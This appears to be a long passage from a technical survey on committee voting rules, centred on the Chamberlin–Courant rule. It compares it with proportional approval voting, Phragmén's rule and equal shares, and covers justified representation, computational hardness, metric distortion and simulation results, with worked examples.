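Breaking the four-way tie by the number of approvals would select {a, c} or {b, c} rather than {a, b}, because c has the most approvals. The approval ballots do not show that v1 and v2 prefer a to c. Borda scores single out {a, b} because they add up the results for all three thresholds, as in the last column.

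### What each ballot asks of voters

An approval ballot for 100 candidates takes 100 yes-or-no decisions, whereas ranking them all can take more than 500 comparisons. But an approval voter has to choose a cutoff. One voter may approve of a single candidate while another with the same ranking approves of ten, either because their standards differ or because they use the ballot differently. Lackner and Skowron report that letting voters choose how many candidates to approve of is usually better than setting a limit.

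The choice of threshold can change the result. If v1 and v2 approve only of a, while v3 and v4 approve of both b and c, then {a, b} and {a, c} tie. If v3 and v4 approve only of b, {a, b} wins outright. Voters who approve of fewer candidates help their favourites more, but are more likely to end up with no approved member on the committee.

A voter who really divides the candidates into two grades, and wants just one acceptable member, cannot gain by misreporting her approvals. Suppose she votes honestly and a winning committee W contains nobody she approves of. W gets no points from her, so a false ballot cannot lower its score. Any committee that would satisfy her already has her vote and still scores no higher than W, and a false ballot cannot raise that committee's score.

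A voter who instead wants as many approved members as possible may gain by lying. With two seats, suppose two voters approve of only a, one approves of a and b, and one approves of only c. The winner is {a, c}, which covers all four voters. If the third voter pretends to approve of only b, {a, b} and {a, c} tie at three voters each, so she has a chance of getting both her candidates. Lackner and Skowron prove in *Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules and Strategic Voting* that ordinary approval voting is the only non-trivial *counting rule* that never rewards such a lie. Under a counting rule, the points a committee receives from a ballot depend only on how many of its members the voter approves of and how many candidates she approves of in total.

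Another advantage of Thiele's rules over Borda scores is that approving of an extra candidate never changes how two committees compare if neither includes that candidate. Lackner and Skowron show that no other counting rules have this property. Borda scores lack it because moving one candidate up a ballot can lower the scores of others. In the four-voter election with full rankings, {a, c} and {b, c} tie with 10 points each. If v2 moves d from last place to second, c drops to third on that ballot and {a, c} wins by 10 to 9, although d is on neither committee.

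### A guarantee for groups without a representative

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2017) introduced an approval-ballot version of the idea that n/k voters are entitled to a seat. A committee provides *justified representation* unless at least n/k voters all approve of a common candidate but none of them approves of any committee member.

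Approval Chamberlin–Courant always provides justified representation. The proof is a swap argument like the one Aziz and colleagues use for Thiele's rules. It starts by assuming that a committee W wins even though at least n/k voters approve of a candidate c and of nobody in W.

1. Add c to W for the moment, which makes k + 1 members.
2. For each member, count the voters who approve of that member and no other. No voter counts towards two members, so the k + 1 counts add up to at most n, and the smallest is at most n/(k + 1).
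3. The count for c is at least n/k, so the smallest count belongs to somebody else.
4. Remove that member. Adding c gained at least n/k voters and the removal loses at most n/(k + 1), so the new committee covers more voters than W. This contradicts the assumption that W wins.

The proof works for any group of more than n/(k + 1) voters. With 100 voters and four seats, 21 voters who agree on a candidate are enough, although the definition requires 25.

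The greedy rule for approval ballots, which always adds the candidate who covers the most new voters, also provides justified representation. Suppose a group of n/k voters all approve a common candidate but approve no one on the final committee. Then each of the k steps must have covered at least n/k new voters, so the committee covers all n voters, including the group, which is a contradiction.

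With Borda scores, the rule can exclude a candidate whom n/k voters rank first, because one voter's large loss can outweigh several small gains. This happens to c in the five-candidate election of the previous section. It cannot happen with approval ballots, because no voter can lose more than one point. If the same four voters approve only of their first choices, c wins a seat.

The guarantee still depends on how many candidates each voter approves of. If those four voters approve of their top two, {a, b} is again among the winning committees, and c may get no seat even though half of the voters approve of c. Justified representation permits this because c's supporters also approve of a.

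Applying the previous section's stability test to approval ballots gives the same condition. In that test, each voter judges a committee by her favourite member. Approval Chamberlin–Courant always passes it, but the Borda version can fail.

### When a large group wants a second seat

Aziz and colleagues give an example with 100 voters and three seats. Ninety-eight voters approve of a and b, one approves of c and one approves of d. Approval Chamberlin–Courant elects c, d and either a or b, because every voter then approves of at least one member, so two voters decide two of the three seats.

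A defender of the rule can reply that b would add nothing for people who already have a. Aziz and colleagues answer that an assembly may need several members for a widely held position, both to reflect its popularity and to present different aspects of it. They make the same point about films on a flight. The usual argument for the Chamberlin–Courant rule assumes each passenger watches only one, but many will watch two on a long flight.

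*Extended justified representation* guarantees more representation to larger groups. If ℓ × n/k voters all approve of the same ℓ candidates, at least one of these voters must approve of ℓ or more committee members. In the example, 98 voters, more than two thirds of the electorate, agree on two candidates, so at least one of these voters should approve of two committee members, but under approval Chamberlin–Courant each of them approves of only one.

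This cannot always be guaranteed for every voter in the group, even for ℓ = 1. Lackner and Skowron give an example with 12 voters, three seats and four candidates. Each candidate has four supporters, enough to claim a seat, and two of them approve of nobody else. Any committee leaves out one candidate, so the two voters who approve only of that candidate have no representative.

*Proportional justified representation* is a weaker condition that requires the committee to include at least ℓ members who are each approved by at least one voter in the group. Approval Chamberlin–Courant fails this too, since the 98 voters together approve of only one committee member.

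Proportional approval voting satisfies both conditions, and the swap argument shows why. A voter with j approved members now contributes 1/j to the count of each, so the counts still add up to at most n. Suppose ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, but each has fewer than ℓ approved members. Then at least one of these candidates is not on the committee. If that candidate is added, each voter in the group contributes at least 1/ℓ to their count, for a total of at least n/k. Some other member of the enlarged committee has a count of at most n/(k + 1), so swapping the two would again improve the committee.

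### Four rules in one election

Lackner and Skowron compare the main rules in an election with 12 voters, seven candidates and four seats:

- Three voters approve of a and b.
- Three approve of a and c.
- Two approve of a and d.
- One approves of b, c and f.
- Three approve of a single candidate each: e, f and g.

Approval Chamberlin–Courant elects {a, e, f, g}, the only committee that covers every voter. But e and g have one supporter each, while b and c have four each and get no seat.

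Under proportional approval voting, a committee gets 1 point from each voter for the first member they approve, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. The committee {a, b, c, f} has the highest score, about 13.83. Two voters approve none of its members, but seven approve two or more.

In Phragmén's rule, which the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in the 1890s, voters buy seats together. Each seat costs one unit of money, and every voter earns money continuously at a rate of one unit per unit of time. As soon as a candidate's supporters together hold one unit, they buy the candidate a seat and their balances return to zero.

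1. At time 1/8, a's eight supporters can pay for a.
2. At time 11/32, the supporters of b can pay. Three of them have been saving only since time 1/8, while the fourth has been saving from the start. The supporters of c can pay at the same moment, and alphabetical order gives the seat to b.
3. At time 55/128, the supporters of c can pay. One of them also paid for b, which causes the delay.
4. At time 5/8, d's two supporters can pay. The committee is {a, b, c, d}.

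The *method of equal shares* gives voters all their money at the start. Each has k/n, here 1/3, and a candidate's supporters split the price as equally as their remaining money allows. If several candidates are affordable, the seat goes to the one for whom the largest payment by any voter is smallest. In this election, a's eight supporters pay 1/8 each. The supporters of b then have 23/24 left between them, just short of the price of 1, and the supporters of c have the same amount. Nobody can buy another seat. Lackner and Skowron recommend filling the remaining seats by Phragmén's rule, starting from the money voters have left, which gives {a, b, c, d} again.

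| Committee | Elected by | Voters with no approved member | With one | With two | With three | Proportional approval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, e, f, g | Approval Chamberlin–Courant | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12.00 |
| a, b, c, f | Proportional approval voting | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 13.83 |
| a, b, c, d | Phragmén's rule, equal shares | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 13.50 |

Phragmén's rule and equal shares can elect different committees. In another of Lackner and Skowron's elections, three voters approve of c and d, two approve of a and b, two approve of a and c, and one approves of b and d. With three seats, Phragmén's rule elects {b, c, d} and equal shares elects {a, c, d}. All four possible committees tie under approval Chamberlin–Courant because each covers every voter.

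The next table compares the four rules, with Lackner and Skowron's verdicts.

| Property | Approval Chamberlin–Courant | Proportional approval voting | Phragmén's rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified representation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proportional justified representation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extended justified representation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Consistency | Yes | Yes | No | No |
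| Committee monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Winner in polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard | Yes | Yes |

For a parliament, the three other rules are better choices than approval Chamberlin–Courant, and two of them are much easier to compute. Approval Chamberlin–Courant has an advantage only for committees where a voter gains little from a second member they approve of.

### Why coverage is harder to approximate

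The greedy rule's guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, also applies to coverage. The guarantee is higher for small committees, and with two seats it is 75%. An election with eight voters shows that the greedy rule can achieve only 75% of the best possible coverage with two seats. Candidate x covers voters 1 to 4, y covers voters 5 to 8, and z covers voters 1, 2, 5 and 6. All three have four supporters, so the greedy rule may choose z first. Adding x or y then covers only two more voters, for a total of six, while {x, y} covers all eight.

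No fast method has a better guarantee for committees of every size. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that achieving any fixed share above 1 − 1/e is NP-hard for maximum coverage. In the elections that make the problem hard, either some k candidates together cover everyone, or the candidates' supporters overlap much as they would by chance. If each member covers a random 1/k of the voters, then k members miss a share of

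(1 − 1/k)ᵏ,

which approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, as k grows. Telling the two kinds of election apart is NP-hard.

With Borda scores, a fast method can guarantee 1 − 1/(k + 1) of the best satisfaction, or 90.9% for ten seats. The difference from approval ballots arises because a ranking gives points to nearly every candidate, including the many in the middle. If a voter approves of five candidates out of 1,000, a random committee of ten has only about a 5% chance of including one of them. If she ranks all 1,000 instead, the same committee gives her, on average, 91% of the points her first choice would bring.

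The higher percentage for rankings therefore comes mostly from a more generous scale. Approval scoring gives no credit for a voter whose representative ranks just below the candidates she approves of, while Borda scoring deducts only a few points. Coverage also becomes easy when voters approve of many candidates. If everyone approves of half the candidates, a random committee of ten leaves, on average, fewer than one voter in a thousand without an approved member.

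### The axioms behind the approval version

Lackner and Skowron also show which axioms lead to approval Chamberlin–Courant. They study rules that rank all possible committees and prove that the counting rules are exactly those that satisfy four conditions:

- **Symmetry.** The names of voters and candidates make no difference.
- **Consistency.** If two separate groups of voters both put W above W′, so does the combined electorate.
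- **Weak efficiency.** A candidate without any approvals is never a better member than one with some.
- **Continuity.** A sufficiently large majority gets its way.

Many rules satisfy all four conditions, including approval voting and proportional approval voting. A fifth condition, *disjoint diversity*, applies to elections that resemble voting for parties, where any two voters approve exactly the same candidates or none in common. It requires some winning committee to include a member of each of the k largest parties, or of every party if there are fewer than k. Approval Chamberlin–Courant is the only rule that satisfies all five conditions, apart from the trivial rule under which all committees always tie.

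Under disjoint diversity, a second approved member must be worth nothing to a voter. Suppose there are two seats, N voters approve of a and b, and one voter approves only of c. Disjoint diversity requires at least one winning committee to include c, however large N is. If a second approved member were worth even a tiny amount, {a, b} would be the only winning committee once N was large enough. A first approved member must also be worth the same to every voter, whether her party has three candidates or thirty, because otherwise a smaller party could take a seat from a larger one.

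Other conditions on party elections lead to other rules. Requiring the D'Hondt method, which assigns seats one at a time, each to the party that would have the most votes per seat after receiving it, leads to proportional approval voting. Approval voting results from requiring all committees of approved candidates to tie when no candidate has more than one supporter. *Axiomatic characterizations of consistent approval-based committee choice rules* (2021) extends the result for approval Chamberlin–Courant to rules that select winning committees without ranking the others.

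The theorem does not show that disjoint diversity is desirable. In the election with 98 like-minded voters, this condition gives each of the two remaining voters a seat. Phragmén's rule and equal shares fall outside the theorem because they are not consistent.

### Smaller groups and small changes

Justified representation guarantees nothing to groups just below the required size. In *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting*, Becker and Frank (2025) therefore lower the requirement from n/k voters to α × n/k and look for the committee that permits the smallest α. This committee minimises the size of the largest group of voters who all approve the same candidate but approve no committee member.

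In one example, a company with four offices of five people elects a committee of three. Each office has a manager, a salesperson, an engineer and two students. Everyone approves of a candidate for their own office. The students approve of no one else, but the four people in each of the other roles also approve of a candidate for that role.

Approval Chamberlin–Courant elects three office candidates, who cover 15 of the 20 people. The five members of the fourth office have no representative, but this doesn't violate justified representation, which applies only to groups of at least 20/3 people. The three role candidates would cover only 12 people and leave out the eight students, no more than two of whom share a candidate. Becker and Frank consider the role committee fairer because no whole office goes unrepresented. The rule counts only how many people are left out, regardless of whether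 they belong to the same group.

The rule can miss the smallest α by a wide margin. For five seats, Becker and Frank arrange 36 voters in six blocks of six. Each block has its own candidate, and five more candidates each have one supporter in every block, with no voter supporting two of them. Five block candidates cover 30 voters and leave out a whole block of six who share a candidate. The five other candidates also cover 30, but the six voters they leave out have no candidate in common. Approval Chamberlin–Courant makes the two committees tie, although the largest unrepresented group with a common candidate has six voters in one case and one in the other. In terms of α, the gap is

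k²/(k + 1)² = 25/36.

Proportional approval voting and Phragmén's rule can do equally badly here. Of the rules tested in Becker and Frank's simulations, approval Chamberlin–Courant came closest to the smallest α for justified representation, but it did poorly on extended justified representation. Finding the smallest α is NP-hard.

Counting covered voters also makes the membership of the committee sensitive to small changes. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026), in *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, prove that adding, removing or moving a single approval can replace every member of an approval Chamberlin–Courant committee. A small election with two seats shows how this can happen:

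- v1 approves of a.
- v2 approves of b and c.
- v3 approves of a and d.
- v4 approves of b and d.

The only committee that covers everyone is {a, b}. If v1 approves of c instead of a, the only such committee is {c, d}, so both members change. Under ordinary approval voting, a change like this can replace at most one member, because it changes the totals of at most two candidates by one point each.

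Proportional approval voting and Phragmén's rule are just as sensitive in the worst case. The change may matter little to voters, since {a, b} still covers three of the four after v1's switch, but it matters to the candidates and to election officials who have to decide whether a counting error could have affected the result. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that finding the smallest number of changes that would alter the result is NP-hard for approval Chamberlin–Courant but takes polynomial time for approval voting.

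## When voters and candidates have real positions

Rankings and approval ballots don't show how far a voter is from each candidate. Sometimes such distances exist, as kilometres between households and clinics or, more loosely, as differences of opinion between citizens and politicians. The Chamberlin–Courant rule uses only the order of each voter's distances, so it can elect a committee that is much farther from the voters than necessary.

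### Three places on a line

Suppose 21 voters fill two seats from three candidates. Candidate x is at kilometre 0, y at kilometre 1 and z at kilometre 1,000. Each voter lives next to her favourite:

- Ten voters at kilometre 0 rank x y z.
- Ten voters at kilometre 1 rank y x z.
- One voter at kilometre 1,000 ranks z y x.

| Committee | Total rank cost | Total distance (km) |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | 1 | 999 |
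| x, z | 10 | 10 |
| y, z | 10 | 10 |

The rule elects {x, y}, although its total distance is almost 100 times that of either of the other two committees. The last voter has to travel 999 kilometres, but this counts as one rank on her ballot, the same as the one kilometre that separates x from y for everyone else. Moving z farther away would leave the ballots unchanged, so there is no limit to how much worse the elected committee can be.

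### Newcomers who win nothing but change the result

Now suppose ten more candidates enter, all just beyond z. The last voter ranks them above y, so the rank cost of {x, y} rises from 1 to 11. The other 20 voters rank them below both x and y, so the rank costs of {x, z} and {y, z} stay at 10. The rule now elects z together with x or y, even though no voter or original candidate has moved and none of the new candidates wins a seat.

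The new result has a much lower total distance, but only by luck. If one more candidate stands at kilometre 0.99, the voters at kilometres 0 and 1 all rank that candidate between x and y. Every committee that includes z then has a misrepresentation score of at least 20, so {x, y} wins again with 11.

This happens because a voter's rank cost is the number of candidates she prefers to her representative, including those with no chance of winning. With real distances, adding a candidate changes the result only if that candidate is elected. The ordinary Borda rule has the same weakness. When three voters rank a b c and two rank b c a, b wins, but if c withdraws, a beats b by 3 points to 2.

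A representative's rank on a voter's ballot is a good substitute for distance when candidates are evenly spread. Along a road with one candidate per kilometre, a voter whose representative is d kilometres away has about 2d candidates closer to her. Ranks exaggerate distances where candidates are crowded together and understate them where candidates are sparse. A region or party could therefore improve its chances by nominating more candidates.

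### The case for ranks

Ranks have advantages over distances. Anshelevich and Zhu (2018), in *Ordinal Approximation for Social Choice, Matching, and Facility Location Problems*, point out that a voter can easily say she prefers one candidate to another, but can hardly give an exact number, such as 2.35, for how much a candidate's victory would hurt her. Even if she could, her 2.35 might mean something different from her neighbour's, because strength of opinion, unlike physical distance, has no common unit.

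Adding up such numbers would also give more weight to voters who use larger ones. A voter who doubled all her distances would double her influence on the total without changing her order of preference. Borda scoring prevents this by letting each voter's ranking add at most m − 1 to the total.

Whether this limit is desirable depends on what the committee is for. If the three candidates are clinic sites, {x, y} is a bad choice, because one person would have to travel 999 kilometres to save ten people one kilometre each. If they are politicians and the positions are opinions, {x, z} gives one extreme voter half the seats. Dummett's condition on solid coalitions requires {x, y} here, since x and y are each the first choice of more than a third of the voters.

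### Metric distortion

*Metric distortion* measures how much a rule can lose by seeing only rankings. Caragiannis, Shah and Voudouris (2022), in *The Metric Distortion of Multiwinner Voting*, define it as the largest possible value of

(total distance for the elected committee) / (total distance for the best committee)

over all ballots and all metric distances that fit those ballots. A distortion of 3 means that the elected committee never has more than three times the lowest possible total distance. Unlike an approximation ratio, distortion does not depend on computing time, because even a rule with unlimited time cannot recover distances that the ballots leave out.

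With a single seat, the best possible distortion for rules that do not use chance is 3. Suppose one voter prefers x and another prefers y, x and y are 2 kilometres apart, and the rule elects x. The voter who prefers y may live at y, and the other halfway between x and y. The total distance is then 2 + 1 = 3 for x and 0 + 1 = 1 for y. Electing y could be just as bad. Rules that achieve 3 have been known since 2020, according to *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets* (Peters, 2026).

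### Two seats

For two seats, the ballots in the three-place example are consistent with many sets of positions. Caragiannis and colleagues use ballots of this kind to show that every rule does badly. If each voter again lives next to her favourite, the total distances are as follows.

| Positions of x, y and z | {x, y} | {x, z} or {y, z} |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 1,000 | 999 | 10 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 10 |
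| 0, 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

Leaving out z makes the ratio infinite in the last case, where the best total is 0, while electing z in the second case gives a committee ten times as far from the voters as the best one. This factor grows in proportion to n as more voters are added at x and y.

The safer choice is to elect z. Caragiannis and colleagues propose a rule called PolarOpposites that always elects z here. It elects any one voter's first choice, and then whichever of the other voters' first choices she ranks lowest. Its distortion is at most 4n + 1, or 85 for 21 voters. The Chamberlin–Courant rule has no such limit, because it elects {x, y} wherever z is.

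### Three seats or more

With at least three seats, no rule that uses only rankings has any limit on its distortion. Pulyassary and Swamy (2025), in *Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election*, prove this with four people who elect three of themselves. Each ranks herself first:

- w ranks w x y z.
- x ranks x w y z.
- y ranks y z x w.
- z ranks z y x w.

These ballots fit two arrangements along a road. In one, w and x live at kilometre 0, y at 1 and z at 2. In the other, w lives at kilometre 0, x at 1, and both y and z at 2.

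| Person left out | Total distance if w and x are neighbours | Total distance if y and z are neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| w or x | 0 | 1 |
| y or z | 1 | 0 |

The best committee leaves out one of the two neighbours, since the other can represent her just as well. But the ballots do not show which two people are neighbours. All four committees tie under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, with a rank cost of 1, so the rule may leave out the wrong person.

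The proof does not depend on dividing by zero, because the wrong choice is still 1,000 times as bad as the right one if the neighbours live a metre apart instead of at the same place. Drawing lots doesn't help, because at least one person must have a positive chance of being left out.

Both examples are on a line, where rankings are single-peaked and the rule's exact winner is easy to find. Fotakis, Gourvès and Patsilinakos note in *On the Distortion of Committee Election with 1-Euclidean Preferences* (2024) that the committee with the lowest total distance would also be easy to compute if the distances were known, so the difficulty here comes from missing information.

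*Fair Committee Selection under Ordinal Preferences and Limited Cardinal Information* (2025) reports that no rule using only rankings achieves constant distortion for committees of three or more seats, even when a committee is judged by its worst-off voter.

### Which member counts

Caragiannis and colleagues also consider voters who care about their distance to the q-th nearest committee member, such as the second or third. The best possible distortion then depends on how q compares with k.

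| Member that counts | Best possible distortion without chance |
|---|---|
| q at most k/3 | Unbounded |
| q above k/3, up to k/2 | Proportional to n |
| q above k/2 | 3 |

When q is more than half the committee size k, any two voters share at least one committee member among their q nearest. Because of this overlap, the costs of whole committees obey the triangle inequality, so one can treat each committee as a single candidate and use a single-winner rule with a distortion of 3.

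Listing every committee is impractical in large elections. A faster method considers only n committees, each consisting of one voter's k favourites. The best of these has at most three times the lowest possible cost. Choosing among them from rankings can raise the cost by up to another factor of 3, so the method has a distortion of at most 9. It runs in polynomial time.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule corresponds to q = 1, the hardest case. Two voters may then have different representatives, so a committee can suit them both however far apart their positions are.

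The problem is also easier if we measure how badly a committee serves a voter by the sum of her distances to all its members. *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules* (2018) proves that one can then fill the seats one at a time with any single-winner rule and keep that rule's distortion bound. But this measure neglects minorities. In *Low Cost, Fair, and Representative Committees in a Metric Space*, Jerrett and Anshelevich (2025) give an example with 51% of people at one end of a line and 49% at the other, where the committee with the lowest sum has all its members at the larger group's end. Chamberlin and Courant counted only one representative per voter to avoid this kind of result.

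### Asking for a few distances

In the four-person election, two questions are enough to find the best committee: how far apart w and x are, and how far apart y and z are. The rule can then leave out someone from the closer pair. Several researchers have studied how many such questions are needed in general.

For voters and candidates on a line, Fotakis and colleagues prove that k − 3 questions are not enough to bound the distortion. With at most 6(k − 3) + 3 questions, or 45 for ten seats, their method guarantees a distortion of at most 5n, where n is the number of voters. It first elects the candidates at the two ends of the line, then repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from those already elected. The same committee is within a factor of 5 of the best for the worst-off voter. With a number of questions proportional to k log n, they achieve a constant distortion for the total.

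Pulyassary and Swamy achieve constant distortion in any metric space, mainly for elections in which every voter is also a candidate. Their method relies on each voter ranking the candidates in order of distance. To find everyone within 5 kilometres of a voter, they ask for her distance to the person in the middle of her list, then repeat this with the upper or lower half. A list of 1,000 names takes about ten questions. Repeating the search for a series of distances, each larger than the last by a fixed factor, gives approximate distances that an ordinary k-median method can then use to choose the committee.

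One method takes a number of questions per voter proportional to log k × log n. A second method questions only a small sample of people, so most voters in a large electorate answer no questions. Its total number of questions grows like k² times a power of log n. Both methods make random choices and can fail, but repeating them makes failure less likely.

These methods work well for locating clinics, because people can measure the distance to each one. They are less convincing for opinions, because they require voters to give numerical answers, which rankings were meant to avoid.

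### Known candidate positions

Anshelevich and Zhu assume instead that the candidates' positions are public but the voters' are not. Possible clinic sites are on a map, and one can estimate politicians' positions from their votes and public statements. If a k-median method has an approximation ratio of β when all distances are known, it can be turned into a method with a distortion of at most

1 + 2β

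that uses only rankings and candidate positions.

For k-median, voters' first choices are enough. We place an imaginary voter at the position of each real voter's first choice, and the method chooses a committee W for these imaginary voters. W* is the best committee for the real voters, and D is its total distance.

1. No voter is farther from her first choice than from the nearest member of W*. The distances between the voters and their first choices therefore add up to at most D.
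2. By the triangle inequality, the imaginary voters' total distance to W* is at most D + D = 2D.
3. The method's committee W is within a factor β of the best for the imaginary voters, so their total distance to it is at most 2βD.
4. A real voter can reach W through her first choice. The total distance is therefore at most D + 2βD.

With unlimited computing time, β is 1 and the distortion is at most 3. In 2018, Anshelevich and Zhu gave a distortion of 6.35 for polynomial-time methods, using the best ratio then available. In October 2026, OpenAI proved a ratio of about 1.736 for a polynomial-time method, and the same formula then gives a distortion of about 4.47.

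This is impossible with rankings alone. In the election with four people, the candidates' positions would show which pair are neighbours.

### An easier comparison

Comparing the elected committee with the best single candidate, instead of the best committee, also avoids the impossibility. *Bi-Criteria Metric Distortion* (2024) shows that on a line, two seats are always enough to include the candidate with the lowest total distance. In general metric spaces, electing all but one of the m candidates can keep the total distance to at most 1 + 2/(m − 1) times that of the best single candidate.

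Peters obtains a bound for much smaller committees. Suppose that, for any outside candidate, at most a share α of the voters prefer that candidate to every committee member. Then the committee's total distance is at most

(1 + α)/(1 − α)

times that of the best single candidate.

To see why, let c be the best single candidate. At least a share 1 − α of the voters prefer some committee member to c, so they are no farther from the committee than from c. By the triangle inequality, the member each of these voters prefers is at most twice as far from c as she is. The distance from c to some member is therefore at most twice these voters' average distance to c. Each remaining voter's distance to that member is at most her distance to c plus the distance from c to the member. Adding up these distances gives the bound.

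As discussed earlier under stability, there is always a five-member committee with α of at most about 46.5%, which gives a ratio of at most 2.74. With 100 members, α can be below 4.91%, and the ratio falls to about 1.10.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule can do much worse than this. In the ten-seat election with 2,001 candidates, the rule leaves out x, although 90% of the voters rank x first. Suppose these voters live next to x, while all other candidates and voters are together 10 kilometres away. The average distance to the elected committee is then 9 kilometres. Electing x alone would reduce it to 1 kilometre, and replacing any committee member with x would reduce it to 0.

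### Proportional committees

Kalayci, Kempe and Kher (2023), in *Proportional Representation in Metric Spaces and Low-Distortion Committee Selection*, ask whether each sufficiently large group of voters has nearby representatives. If a group has at least α × n/k voters, rounding n/k up, the total distance from its voters to their nearest committee members must be at most γ times their total distance to any single candidate. A group t times as large must satisfy a similar bound, which compares its voters' distances to their t nearest committee members with their distances to any other t candidates.

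This standard allows losses that affect only a few isolated voters. In the election with four people, n/k rounds up to 2. If w and x are neighbours and the committee leaves out z, its total distance is 1 instead of 0. But only z is affected, and no pair of voters has a lower total distance to any single candidate than to this committee.

Kalayci and colleagues use a version of the Expanding Approvals Rule, which Aziz and Lee proposed in 2020. It works from rankings alone:

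1. Each voter begins by approving only her first choice.
2. When n/k voters, rounded up, approve the same candidate, that candidate wins a seat and those voters take no further part.
3. The remaining voters approve one more candidate each, moving down their ballots, and the process continues.
4. If seats remain empty at the end, any candidates may fill them.

In the earlier election with five candidates and two seats, two voters rank c a b d e, one ranks a d e b c and one ranks b e d a c. Two approvals are enough for a seat, so c wins one immediately. The last two voters share no candidate in their top two, but both rank d and e in their top three. Either d or e can win the second seat, depending on which voter's ballot comes first. The Chamberlin–Courant rule, however, does not elect c.

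For every α above 1, the Expanding Approvals Rule guarantees

γ ≈ 1 + 6.71 × α/(α − 1).

With 1,000 voters, ten seats and α = 2, every group of at least 200 voters has a total distance to the committee of at most 14.4 times its total distance to any single candidate. This factor is large, but it does not grow with the number of voters or seats. Part of the loss is unavoidable even when all the distances are known, because for α close to 1, some elections have no committee that achieves a factor γ as low as 1/(4(α − 1)).

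Kalayci and colleagues also prove a guarantee for groups of the usual size, n/k. For any such group and any candidate c, at least one voter in the group has a representative at most 5.71 times as far away as c. For rules that use the full distances, the best known factor is 2.41. No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a factor below about 4.23.

This guarantee is weaker than the stability condition, which sometimes no committee can meet. It allows n/k voters to prefer the same outsider to the whole committee, but at least one of them cannot gain very much.

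Proportionality can conflict with a low total distance from voters to their nearest committee members, even when all the distances are known. In an example like one of Jerrett and Anshelevich's, 98 people live at kilometre 0, one at kilometre 1 and one at kilometre 1.1, and they elect three of themselves. Only a committee with one member from each place has a total distance of 0, so no other committee is within a constant factor of the best. But the 98 people make up more than two thirds of the electorate, so a proportional committee would give them at least two seats. The conflict is much milder if the total includes each voter's distance to every member. Jerrett and Anshelevich prove that some proportional committee then always has at most twice the lowest possible total.

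### Bands of satisfaction

The most recent approach replaces distances with numerical satisfaction. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) assumes that each voter divides 1 unit of satisfaction among the candidates. A committee's value to a voter can be the satisfaction she assigns to her favourite member. Strength of preference therefore matters, but no voter can gain influence by using larger numbers.

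Voters do not have to report the exact amounts. Instead, the rule announces t thresholds, each lower than the last by the same factor, and voters sort the candidates into the bands between them. The rule counts every candidate at the lower end of their band and elects the committee with the highest total. Here distortion compares the best possible satisfaction with what the elected committee provides. It is at most

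2 × (2m)^(1/t).

For 100 candidates, this is 400 with one threshold, 11.7 with three and 3.9 with eight. The distortion stays constant if the number of thresholds grows in proportion to log m. For committees of a fixed size, Latifian and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can improve on the growth rate m^(1/t), whichever thresholds it uses.

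## 2017 to 2026: How the rule behaves in simulated and real elections

To learn how the Chamberlin–Courant rule behaves outside worst-case examples, researchers apply it to simulated voters, or to real ballots that people cast under another rule. The rule is hard to observe directly because no country uses it. According to Boratyn and Stolicki (2026), in *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules*, the only ranked rules that national elections use to fill several seats are the single transferable vote, the single non-transferable vote and, in a few marginal cases, k-Borda.

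### Where the winners stand

The experiment on a plane by Elkind and colleagues, with 200 voters, 200 candidates and 20 seats, also compares the exact rule with six others. Voters and candidates come from the same distribution, for which there are four versions:

- evenly spread over a square
- evenly spread over a disc
- one cluster that is densest at the centre, like a society where moderate views are the most common
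- four smaller clusters, like the supporters of four parties.

Elkind and colleagues mapped the winners of 10,000 elections for each distribution. They measured imbalance by the variance of the number of winners in each quarter of the plane, as they did for the fast methods. One of the rules, Harmonic Borda, lies between k-Borda and the Chamberlin–Courant rule. It counts the full Borda score of a voter's highest-ranked committee member, half the score of the second, a third of the score of the third, and so on.

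| Rule | Where the winners fall | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Monroe | Almost as under the Chamberlin–Courant rule | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | Widely spread, in dense and sparse bands | 0.77 to 0.87 |
| Single transferable vote | Much like the voters | 0.99 to 1.15 |
| Harmonic Borda | Fairly evenly over the central area, not at the extremes | 1.29 to 1.46 |
| Single non-transferable vote | Like the voters overall, but unevenly in each election | 2.79 to 3.29 |
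| k-Borda | Close together at the centre | 3.65 to 4.74 |
| Bloc | Mostly in lopsided groups away from the centre | 9.66 to 18.71 |

The bands under the Chamberlin–Courant rule are easiest to see on the square and the disc. Many winners are near the edge, where candidates have fewer rivals, but few are right at the edge, where too few voters are close by. Once somebody near the edge has a seat, their neighbours add little, so a sparse band lies next to the dense one. With four clusters, the rule tends to elect candidates at the centre of each cluster over those slightly farther out. Elkind and colleagues judged every committee they inspected to be diverse, but warn that the rule is systematically biased against candidates in certain places.

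For parliaments they prefer the single transferable vote, whose winners are distributed more like the voters. The high variance of k-Borda is misleading because its winners all stand near the point where the four quarters meet, so small random shifts move several of them from one quarter to another.

The Monroe and Chamberlin–Courant rules give similar results here largely because voters and candidates come from the same distribution. Monroe's rule assigns exactly ten voters to each member, and about 80% of the members elected under the Chamberlin–Courant rule represented between 7 and 13 voters.

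In another test, Elkind and colleagues placed voters in one square and candidates in another, with the squares overlapping at one corner. Only a quarter of the voters were in the overlap. The Monroe rule and the single transferable vote elected more candidates from the corner of the overlap nearest to the other voters, whereas the Chamberlin–Courant rule elected candidates from across the overlap. Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, one member near that corner can represent any number of voters, but the Monroe rule needs several to represent the same voters.

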